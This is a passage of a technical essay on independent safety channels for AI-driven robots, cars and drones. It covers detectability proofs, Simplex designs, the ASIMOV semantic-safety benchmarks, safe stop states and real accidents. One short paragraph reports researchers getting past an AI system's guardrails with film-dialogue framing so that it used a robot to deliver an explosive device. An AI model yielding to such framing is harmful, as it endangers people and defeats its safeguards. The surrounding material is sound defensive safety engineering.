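The best possible rule for a single reading does much worse than the theorem's limit, so designers should treat the limit only as an upper bound. Averaging 25 readings nearly solves the problem, but at 20 readings a second it takes 1.25 seconds, long enough for someone to walk 2 metres. If the bin and the person are exactly the same height, δ is 0 however many readings the filter averages. The filter can then allow full speed beside the bin at most 1% of the time.

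The theorem applies to every filter, whether learned or written by hand, because it depends only on the readings. A different kind of sensor can help by raising δ. A thermal camera would easily distinguish the person from the bin, unless the bin held parts fresh from a furnace.

Wan and colleagues stress that a machine can still operate safely when it cannot tell two situations apart. Designers can rule out one of them in advance, for instance with a fence that keeps people away from the bin. They can also restrict the machine to actions that are safe in both situations, for instance by having it pass the bin at the speed allowed beside a person. If no such action exists, the filter can hand over to the fallback. The protective separation distance is an example of restricting the machine, because it is set as if everything in the field were a walking person, even though this reduces output.

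### Obstacle detection with a proof

If the safety channel relies on range sensing, engineers need a rule for determining exactly what it will detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derived such a rule, called a detectability model, for an existing lidar algorithm with no learned parts. *Perception Simplex* then built a safety channel for cars around that algorithm.

The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. For each direction, the algorithm compares the points where neighbouring beams land. The line from one point to the next is level on flat ground and vertical on the back of a car. If the angle of this line changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm classifies what the beam has hit as an obstacle.

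The central proof takes a few lines. If two beams hit a vertical surface, the angle has to rise from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps. At least one step is therefore 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. Beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller for two of them to hit it. (Under an additional condition, one beam is enough.) The result is a simple bound:

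y ≥ kx + b

The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if this inequality holds, where k and b depend on the lidar and its settings. From the distance at which detection is certain, Bansal and colleagues calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time:

v(max) = √( (a·L)² + 2a·D ) − a·L

Here a is the car's deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, the height of a saloon car's rear, with a = 7.5 metres per second squared and L = 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. At that speed, D is about 21 metres, only about a fifth of the lidar's 100-metre range. The assumed delay is optimistic, since the slowest measured runs of the safety software add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4 metres per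 second.

Weather has a much larger effect. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze the range would be 10 metres, and the formula gives a speed limit of about 12 metres per second. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre, and the guarantee would no longer hold, because the algorithm needs at least one beam to reach the ground in front of the obstacle and the lowest beam lands 3.9 metres away. The proof also excludes highly transparent or absorbent surfaces and thin sheets seen edge-on.

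While the car drives, the safety channel compares the obstacles it detects with those the AI has detected. If the AI has missed one that the car could hit within its stopping time, the channel applies the brakes.

Two tests support the design. In the first, the team ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. This is much weaker evidence than 7,565 independent trials would be, because the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves and many of the obstacles are the same vehicles in successive frames. The second test consisted of 2,400 simulated runs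 towards a stationary vehicle, some with the AI's detections deliberately removed. The safety channel did as well as a car that braked from the start when the speed was below the limit, but had more collisions above it.

The guarantee covers only one kind of error, an obstacle missing from the AI's list. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety channel brakes until the AI detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit it. The researchers defend this because hitting a deer can be better than swerving into other traffic, and their channel cannot determine which is worse. But the channel would also release the brakes if the AI detected a child and failed to brake. A factory scanner gives stronger protection because it stops the arm whatever the AI has detected.

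### Synergistic Simplex

The 2022 design brakes too often because lidar can detect a parked car but not whether the car is in the same lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting each channel send information to the other.

When the AI proposes an unsafe action, the safety channel sends back the constraint that the action violates and requests a different action. It checks the new proposal and brakes if that is unsafe too. The safety channel also uses the AI's lane detection to choose its response to obstacles. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

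The team tested the two directions in separate simulators because the driving network in the main simulator, CARLA, could not accept constraints. In CARLA, the car drove past or towards a parked obstacle that the AI had missed, ten times in each arrangement. There was no other traffic, and the weather was clear.

| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
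|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, using the AI's lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car stopped safely under both safety designs but never finished the route. In the other simulator, where the planner could accept constraints, the car replanned and completed 29 of 39 runs.

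Lane information from the AI loosens the safety channel's reaction, contrary to the earlier rule that such information should only make limits stricter. Bansal and colleagues therefore define when a safety channel may use an output of the AI. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how errors spread. The safety channel may use an output if no chain of arrows connects it with the supervised function, here obstacle detection. This rules out anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because one error could then mislead both channels. It also rules out anything that depends on obstacle detection, such as the planned path.

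The proof shows that if only obstacle detection fails, the car is as safe as in the 2022 design. It assumes that the lanes are correct, the sensors work, and the obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

The assumption about the lanes matters most when lane estimation and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a wrong lane estimate leads to a dangerous path half the time and misleads the safety channel half the time, while an unsupervised detection failure is dangerous 90% of the time. If both functions fail, the paper's formulas give a 95% chance of danger for the AI alone, 50% for Perception Simplex and 72.5% for Synergistic Simplex. Synergistic Simplex provides less protection than Perception Simplex in this case in order to avoid needless braking.

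Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that detects its lanes wrongly is in danger anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that lane detection is a mature technology. Their argument is reasonable on a well-marked motorway. But in their test, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could spoil both outputs at once. Nobody has measured how often that happens, and the case for using the AI's lane detection depends on it being rare.

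### Action safety and decision safety

Even with better sensing, designers would still have to specify what the channel should prevent. Action safety concerns the movement itself: whether the robot collides with something, presses too hard or exceeds its joint limits. Decision safety concerns whether the act was right in its context.

A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove passes every test of action safety and starts a fire. An action can also fail such tests and still be right. Chest compressions can break ribs, but they are the right response when someone's heart has stopped, whereas the same force on a healthy person is an assault. Carrying a knife is unremarkable near an adult but dangerous within a toddler's reach.

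The safety channels described so far check distance, speed, force, position and balance. Increasingly, a foundation model (a large general-purpose network such as the one inside a VLA) decides what to pick up, where to put it and whom to give it to. Usually no verified component checks those decisions. Critics conclude that engineers have built safeguards for the part of the problem they already knew how to solve. The part without safeguards grows as people can instruct robots more freely.

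Accident statistics suggest that much of the risk in a home lies outside action safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A speed limit on a robot's arm would do little to prevent most of these. In a factory cell that handles only assessed parts, however, the model makes few decisions, and contact with the arm remains the main hazard.

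The limit theorem explains why some decisions are hard to supervise. A necessary chest compression and an assault can produce identical force sensor readings, so δ is 0. A filter that allows at most 1% of the assaults can then allow at most 1% of the compressions. A heart monitor would help distinguish them. But no sensor directly measures purpose or consent, because they are not physical quantities. Someone has to supply that information, for instance a paramedic who turns a key to authorise the treatment.

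### Written rules and the ASIMOV tests

One response is to give the robot rules about meaning as well as movement, such as "do not put hot objects near children". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of such rules a robot constitution. The paper describes a way to generate the rules automatically and amend them when they prove too crude. It also introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for testing whether models recognise undesirable behaviour.

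A written rule only works if the robot can detect when it applies. To follow the rule about hot objects, the robot has to recognise "hot", "near" and "child" in a kitchen it has never seen before. Even when the rule is clear, the perception it depends on may come from an unverified network.

Jindal and colleagues tested that ability with ASIMOV-2.0. They used reports from US hospital emergency departments to generate 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and had people label the right answers. Another 164 images tested whether a model could respect a particular robot's limits. For example, the robot can lift at most 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects the robot may pick up. The results are for leading general-purpose models of September 2025.

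| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92% correct on average for the three best models |
| Judge how a proposed action would affect the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Recognise the risk in a video | Accuracy 27% lower than for text with Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower with GPT-5 |
| Name the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
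| Respect the robot's stated limits | Violations in 39% to 75% of cases |

The models contained a good deal of general knowledge about danger but were worse at judging actions and at applying that knowledge to a particular robot body. Timing also matters, because a person can walk 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds. The models performed better with more time to reason, and those that the team trained to reason about a robot's limits outperformed all the others.

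Parada (2026) introduced a successor test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands to the robot, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and in tests with people close to the robot. According to Parada, the model can also bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too near. This function is useful, but it depends on a learned model in the primary channel, so it cannot replace a separate scanner.

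Researchers also disagree about what such tests prove. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that rule-following and yes-or-no questions do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and can make a safe decision. Their benchmark, published in November, has 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 that follow a situation over time. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. ASIMOV-Agentic measures how a model behaves under test conditions but does not certify the whole robot or determine what that robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

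People can also word instructions in ways that get a model to break its rules. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* describes a case in which researchers got around an AI system's guardrails by framing their instructions as film dialogue, and the system used a robot to deliver an explosive device.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic rules as one imperfect layer among several, alongside physical and operational safeguards. In this Swiss cheese model, each layer has gaps in different places. This is a sensible way to use rules that sometimes fail, but an unusual scene may cause several layers to fail at once, like the dependent failures described in the previous section.

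### Physical limits in place of judgement

Defenders of the simple safety channel reply that it can often prevent harm without understanding the AI's decision. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as protected zones around people. A robot should not need a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether it may swing a heavy arm near someone's face.

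The same approach works for hazards other than collisions. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home resident who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The robot might misjudge what that means for fragile skin, but a mixing valve that never delivers water above 43°C prevents scalding whatever the robot decides. Here are some ways to treat the other cases:

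| Harmful decision | Possible physical limit | What the limit costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft toy on a hot stove | The gripper cannot release anything above a hot plate | The robot cannot put a pan there either |
| Cleaning fluid in a drinking glass | The robot cannot open the cupboard with the chemicals | The robot cannot clean, and someone may leave a bottle out |
| Knife within a toddler's reach | The robot cannot open the knife drawer | The robot cannot help with much of the cooking |
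| Unjustified chest compressions | A force limit for all contact with people | The robot cannot resuscitate anyone |

Limits like these are attractive because engineers can verify them and a persuasive instruction cannot change them. Some also make the home safer when a person does the task. However, they often work by removing an ability. That is acceptable for a robot that only fetches laundry, but not for one a family bought to cook.

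Adding another measurement can sometimes let the channel tell safe objects from dangerous ones. A temperature sensor alone cannot distinguish a pan from a toy, but a metal detector in the gripper could, and the channel could then allow only metal objects on the hot plate. That rule would still allow a sealed tin of beans, which can burst when heated. Each added measurement covers a hazard that somebody has thought of and can measure, so this approach is strong against common, well-understood dangers and much weaker against the rare ones deliberately included in ASIMOV-2.0.

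Physical limits also cannot make a robot act. In one ASIMOV-2.0 scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from the grandmother's pill case in their mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother immediately. A robot that stands still stays within every limit on speed, force and distance, but the child may still swallow the pill.

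## Safe states and needless interventions

Stopping a robot can do harm even when nobody needs its help. The two-channel argument depends on the safety channel always having a safe state to put the machine in. The bracket-sorting arm nearly always has one, but a machine in the air, on two legs or in fast traffic may have no safe state it can reach.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

If a safety channel cuts a drone's motors at a height of 30 metres, the drone falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at almost 90 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is better, but it needs working motors and position sensors, and it lasts only as long as the battery. Landing needs clear ground below.

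A walking humanoid can stand still under power if both feet are on the ground. In mid-stride it has to finish the step first, and the spot where its foot will land has to be clear. Because it needs power to stay balanced, it has to kneel or sit down before anyone can switch it off.

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. At 130 kilometres per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 147 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 93 kilometres per hour. Pulling over avoids this, but the car has to steer across other lanes to do it, using whatever sensors still work.

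Even a fixed arm can be dangerous when it stops, depending on what it holds or presses against. A gripper that relies on compressed air may drop a heavy casting when the pressure fails, unless a spring or valve keeps it closed. An arm that freezes while tipping a ladle of molten aluminium keeps pouring. If an arm has pinned someone against a table, locking its joints with brakes keeps the person trapped, perhaps with a hot workpiece against the skin.

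### Staged responses

For such machines, designers can give the safety channel several responses, from slowing down to cutting the power. The gentler responses require more of the machine to be working.

| Response | What has to work | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Motors, speed measurement | The danger is already too close |
| Hold position under power | Motors, position sensors, any balance control | The arm is pouring, or has pinned someone |
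| Set the load down | Also the gripper, and a surface known to be clear | Someone's hand is on the surface |
| Retreat | Also sensors that cover the way out | Somebody is standing behind the machine |
| Power off | Brakes or springs, where the machine has them | The machine is flying or balancing |

Holding position resembles a category 2 stop on a factory machine, and cutting the power at once is a category 0 stop.

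The right order of safe states depends on the time available and on what has failed. Suppose an arm is carrying a hot pan when a person appears 2.5 metres away and approaches at 1.6 metres per second, which gives the arm about 1.6 seconds. It can stop and hold still in 0.4 seconds but needs three seconds to set the pan down, so it should hold first and set the pan down once the person has moved away. If its joint sensors fail instead, it cannot find the table reliably and has to power off with the brakes on.

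When a safe state needs active control, the parts that provide that control also need an integrity level. A fixed arm's protective stop relies on a scanner, a safety PLC and a way to cut the power. A humanoid's balanced standstill also relies on the battery, the balance controller and the leg motors. If each of 12 leg joints fails once in a million hours, and the robot needs all of them to stay upright, joint failures alone cause 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ falls per hour. This rate is in the PL a range, while most industrial robots need PL d. In a fleet of a thousand such humanoids, one would fall about every three and a half days of continuous operation. Designers can reduce the danger with redundant motors, or with legs that fold under the robot when a joint fails, but they cannot reuse a fixed arm's safety case unchanged.

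### An approved exit for each phase

In *Physical AI Safety*, published in the trade magazine Automation World in November, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create its own risks. Existing standards for machine states and batch processes may already define some of these exits, and valves that move to a set position when they lose power may provide others, but engineers should verify that these cover every case.

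For an arm that ladles molten aluminium into a mould, an exit plan could look like this:

| Phase | Exit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the furnace with an empty ladle | Hold, then power off | There is nothing to spill |
| Filling the ladle | Lift it out, level it and hold | The arm should not stay in the furnace |
| Carrying the full ladle | Slow down gently and hold it level | A hard stop would spill metal |
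| Pouring | Tip the ladle back, then hold | A frozen arm would keep pouring |

The proposal also covers cases in which nothing is wrong with the machine but someone withdraws its authorisation, because a work permit has expired or conditions no longer pass the action gate described earlier. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but unauthorised. The robot then usually has time for a gentle exit, whereas it may have time only for a hold if a person is in its path.

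To test the plan, engineers would withdraw authorisation at random points and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. They would also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. Random testing is good for finding transitions that the planners forgot, but it can take many attempts. If the robot behaves wrongly only during a 0.2-second transition in a 20-second cycle, each test has a 1% chance of finding the problem, and the testers need about 300 tests for a 95% chance. They should therefore also aim some tests at the transitions between phases.

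### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one on the technical causes.

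| Seconds after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
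| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and starts to bring the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software made the car either pull over or remain stationary, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Because the software misclassified this as a side collision, it commanded the car to pull over. The car's body had hidden much of the pedestrian from its lidar just before the impact, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

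Engineers had designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the kind of state the KTH supervisor also aims for. Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable, stopped condition and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The car had to move to reach that condition at the roadside, and it had to determine whether moving was safe just after a collision, when its perception of its surroundings was least reliable.

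Koopman recommends that after detecting a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. In this case, a wait of perhaps ten seconds might have been enough, since the remote staff connected within five. Waiting can block traffic, and Cruise had faced strong criticism for cars that did so. But on a street with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, a short delay is worth accepting to avoid such an injury. The choice is harder on a motorway, because other cars may hit the stationary one.

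The dragging ended because the car detected that its wheels were not moving as they should and stopped, which is a much simpler check than recognising a person. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A separate safety channel could also run such a check, preferably responding faster than the four seconds that passed here between the start of the dragging and the start of the final stop.

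In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 10 miles per hour, that is once in 1 million to 10 million hours, the same range that PL d allows for dangerous failures. But if each of the 950 recalled cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations.

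### Flight 903 and its blank displays

A safety channel can also cause harm by acting when nothing is wrong. Redundancy can make this more likely, as Littlewood and Rushby note, because either channel in a one-out-of-two arrangement can trigger the response alone. If each channel needlessly stops the machine once every 1,000 hours, at different times, the pair stops it about once every 500 hours.

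On a road, a needless stop can cause a crash. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) reports that Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 because the vehicles could brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached from behind.

The monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 intervened at an even worse moment. On 12 May 1997, the Airbus A300 was levelling off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, when it stalled, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened to the displays.

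The computers that drew the main flight displays monitored how fast values such as the roll angle changed. When the roll rate exceeded their limit of 40 degrees per second, they began a reset and self-test, and the pilots lost their main displays for two to three seconds, "when the situation was at its gravest", as the first officer put it. The pilots still had standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

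NTSB (1997) attributed the accident to the crew, who had let the aircraft become too slow and then used poor technique to recover from the stall. The monitor did not cause the upset, but the reset removed accurate information when the pilots most needed it. The NTSB recommended changing the software to prevent this during an upset.

A humanoid robot that trips may move its joints faster than it ever does while walking. If a monitor treats those speeds as a sensor fault and resets the balance controller, the robot will fall even if it could have recovered. Comparing the reading with that of a second, independent sensor is a better test than a fixed speed limit, because both sensors will detect the movement if it is real.

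### Emergency braking in the Uber crash

Fear of needless interventions can also lead engineers to disable a safety channel. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. According to the NTSB's accident report, this braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

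Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. These are integration problems and don't show that the Volvo system was unsuitable as a safety channel.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the real car was travelling at about 43 to 44 miles per hour, around the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

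Uber's own software also suppressed hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. During that second, it checked the danger or waited for the human operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown.

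In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The suppression ended with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of detection, with instant brake response, would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 kilometres per hour. The operator, who was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, had been looking down for five of the last six seconds.

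Uber resumed testing that December with the Volvo braking active. Engineers had changed the frequencies of Uber's radars and set rules for which braking command took priority. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

A much shorter confirmation can still be worthwhile. Suppose a monitor checks for danger 20 times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. It then stops the machine needlessly about every 1.4 hours. If it waits for two alarms in a row, and its errors are independent, needless stops happen about every 16 years. The extra 50 milliseconds add 13 centimetres to the protective separation distance in the earlier example. In practice, a reflection that causes one false alarm will often cause the next one too, so the benefit is usually smaller.

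### Fraunhofer's safety envelope for a robot arm

In a factory, needless interventions mainly reduce output. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a study for Hitachi of the trade-off between safety and output. A simulated arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the shared space in different ways. The arm's path planner had learned by trial and error, which gives no safety guarantee. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, added a "safety envelope", measures that protect, monitor and check the planner while it runs.

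The team ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the task completed. Each measure raised the safety rate, and all of them together raised it further, which suggests that they covered different weaknesses. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but its project description gives neither the safety rate nor the completion rate, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-off for their own cells.

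The output lost to a needless stop also depends on how long the restart takes. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds and the envelope needlessly stops 2% of runs. If a worker needs two minutes to restart the arm, the average run takes 22.4 seconds and output falls by 11%. If the arm resumes automatically after five seconds, output falls by only 0.5%.

Frequent needless stops can also make people careless. With the two-minute restart, the arm would stop needlessly about three times an hour. If a real danger occurred once in 1,000 hours, workers would see about 3,200 needless stops for every justified one. They would probably start acknowledging the stops without looking, or find a way to bypass the safety channel.

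### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows that a safety channel can take over from a skilled operator without constantly interfering. It predicts an F-16 fighter's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a stored terrain map. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then hands back control. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system recovered the aircraft.

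Three requirements governed the design, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them too often. A system that could prevent every ground collision would prevent only about 90% of them if pilots switched it off for a tenth of their flying time. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

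To avoid interfering, the system has to act late. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 900 kilometres per hour loses roughly 200 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. If the system acted two seconds earlier than necessary, it would take control 250 metres higher and interrupt many deliberate low-level flights.

In tests that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. After the first four saves, the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. The count of saves does not show how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

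A version for small civilian aircraft has much less evidence behind it. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, report few needless activations in 61.3 hours of test flights. Even with none, that much flying would show with 95% confidence only that needless activations occur less than once in about 20 hours.

Designers of physical AI cannot simply copy the F-16's priorities. The F-16's system avoids terrain, which does not move, and one manoeuvre works in most situations, while a robot has to deal with moving people. The Air Force already trusted its trained pilots to fly without the system, so every crash the system prevented was a gain. A robot's safety case may rest entirely on the safety channel because nobody can verify the AI. In that case, preventing harm has to come before avoiding interference, and the designers have to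 reduce needless interventions by improving the sensors or the AI.

### Decisions for each machine

No single set of rules fits all these machines. Designers have to decide in which order the safety channel responds, how many needless interventions are acceptable, and who may restart the machine. Here are some plausible starting points:

| Machine | Order of responses | Main cost of a needless intervention | Who may restart it |
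|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with brackets | Slow, hold, power off | Lost output | The arm itself after a slowdown, a worker after a stop |
| Humanoid | Slow, stand, kneel, power off | Lost output, and a risk of falling | A worker who can see the robot |
| Robotaxi | Slow, then stop or pull over, depending on the road | A crash from behind, blocked traffic | Remote staff, or people at the scene after a collision |
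| Drone | Hover, return or land, then motors off | A landing in the wrong place | An operator who has checked the drone |

The acceptable rate of needless stops depends partly on the staff available. If 1,000 delivery robots each stop needlessly once every ten hours, they need 100 restarts an hour. At three minutes each, this keeps five remote operators busy full time. A company with only two operators would be tempted to let the robots restart themselves.

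Automatic restart is reasonable if the safety channel can confirm that the danger has gone, for example when a scanner covers the whole area in which a person could stand. The F-16 can hand back control because it can check that its new path clears the terrain. A robotaxi cannot check the space beneath it as easily after a collision, so a person should decide whether it restarts.

Designers also have to decide whether anyone may override the safety channel while it is acting. The F-16's test team at first let pilots override the system at any time. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes an engineer who found that even a slight override in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. A human override therefore needs limits during a recovery that leaves no room for error. A command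 to remain stationary after an accident is different, and a robotaxi should let people at the scene block it from moving without first reaching an operator. Eight minutes after the Cruise collision, emergency responders used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it where it was while they freed the pedestrian.

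## Whether the safety channel may itself use AI

A safety channel could use a learned model to distinguish a person from a pallet in front of a robot. That would prevent many needless stops and reveal some hazards that simple sensors miss. But the channel would then contain the kind of component it is meant to guard against. The risk depends largely on whether the model can only restrict the machine further or can also lift a restriction.

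### The argument for keeping AI out

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an article of July 2026, takes the strict view. AI may choose a warehouse robot's route, but a separate layer with verifiable logic has to decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. A chatbot that invents a fact is a nuisance, while the same kind of error in a 3,000-pound vehicle can injure someone. The underlying argument runs as follows:

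1. A safety function can have a SIL or PL only if engineers have specified it fully and verified it against that specification.
2. They can do neither for a learned component.
3. The last layer that protects people needs a SIL or PL.
4. The last layer therefore has to be conventional.

IEC 61508 supports the demand for specification and verification. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), the standard's software part lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make a program harder to understand, predict and test against its specification. The paper found only one safety standard that allowed AI, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and only because it did not mention the subject. The IEC 61508 entry is weaker than a general ban, since its heading is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which concerns software that repairs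 faults, and "not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique has to justify it.

Conventional sensors do not have a full specification of a person either. The maker of a laser scanner shows that it detects a dark test cylinder, typically 70 millimetres across, that reflects about 2% of the light. Engineers then assume that a human leg is at least as easy to detect. The cylinder is a stand-in for a person that engineers can specify, and it is harder to find one for a neural network that detects people in camera images.

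Testing could in principle replace a specification. ISO/IEC suggest choosing the size of the test database for a person detector from the target failure rate. If people enter a robot cell 20 times an hour and the detector may miss at most one person per million hours, it may miss at most one entry in 20 million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 60 million independent entries without a miss. PL figures normally cover component failures, not overlooked people, but a person is just as unprotected when the channel overlooks them as when a component fails.

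The claim that nobody can verify a learned component is convincing when the component is a large network. Engineers usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test it separately. ISO/IEC point out that this does not work for a network, because training data added for one risk can affect how the network handles the others. If a detector misses people in white overalls, its developers can add pictures of them to the training data, but they then have to check that it still finds people lying on the floor.

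However, the claim does not hold for every learned component. If a program learns three coefficients that predict braking distance from speed and load, an engineer can read the formula and check it over the whole permitted range. ISO/IEC would let developers treat such a model like conventional software, so the difficulty comes more from a model's complexity than from its having learned from data.

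An integrity level also does not protect against a hazard outside the specification. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey warehouse in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system took no account of what it was carrying. The article recommends a risk assessment of each site, which ANSI R15.08 Part 2 now requires. This is sensible, but the assessors also have to know which of the many products in a warehouse are dangerous. The accident supports the strict view less than the article suggests, because the safety system that missed the hazard was a conventional one.

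### The argument for learned perception

The first argument for the opposing view is that a safety channel that cannot take context into account makes some work impractical. NVIDIA describes autonomous forklifts whose sensors wrongly detect cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklifts crawl or stop while loading. Certified radars and 3D cameras can monitor a volume instead of a single plane, but they generally detect only the presence of an object. As more robots work outside cages, the safety channel has to react more often to objects that pose no danger.

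A learned detector can also protect people whom a conventional sensor misses, such as someone climbing across the workbench in the bracket-sorting cell. A camera network that found 95% of these people would remove most of that risk, even without an integrity level. Excluding it because nobody can verify it would leave all of them undetected instead of 5%.

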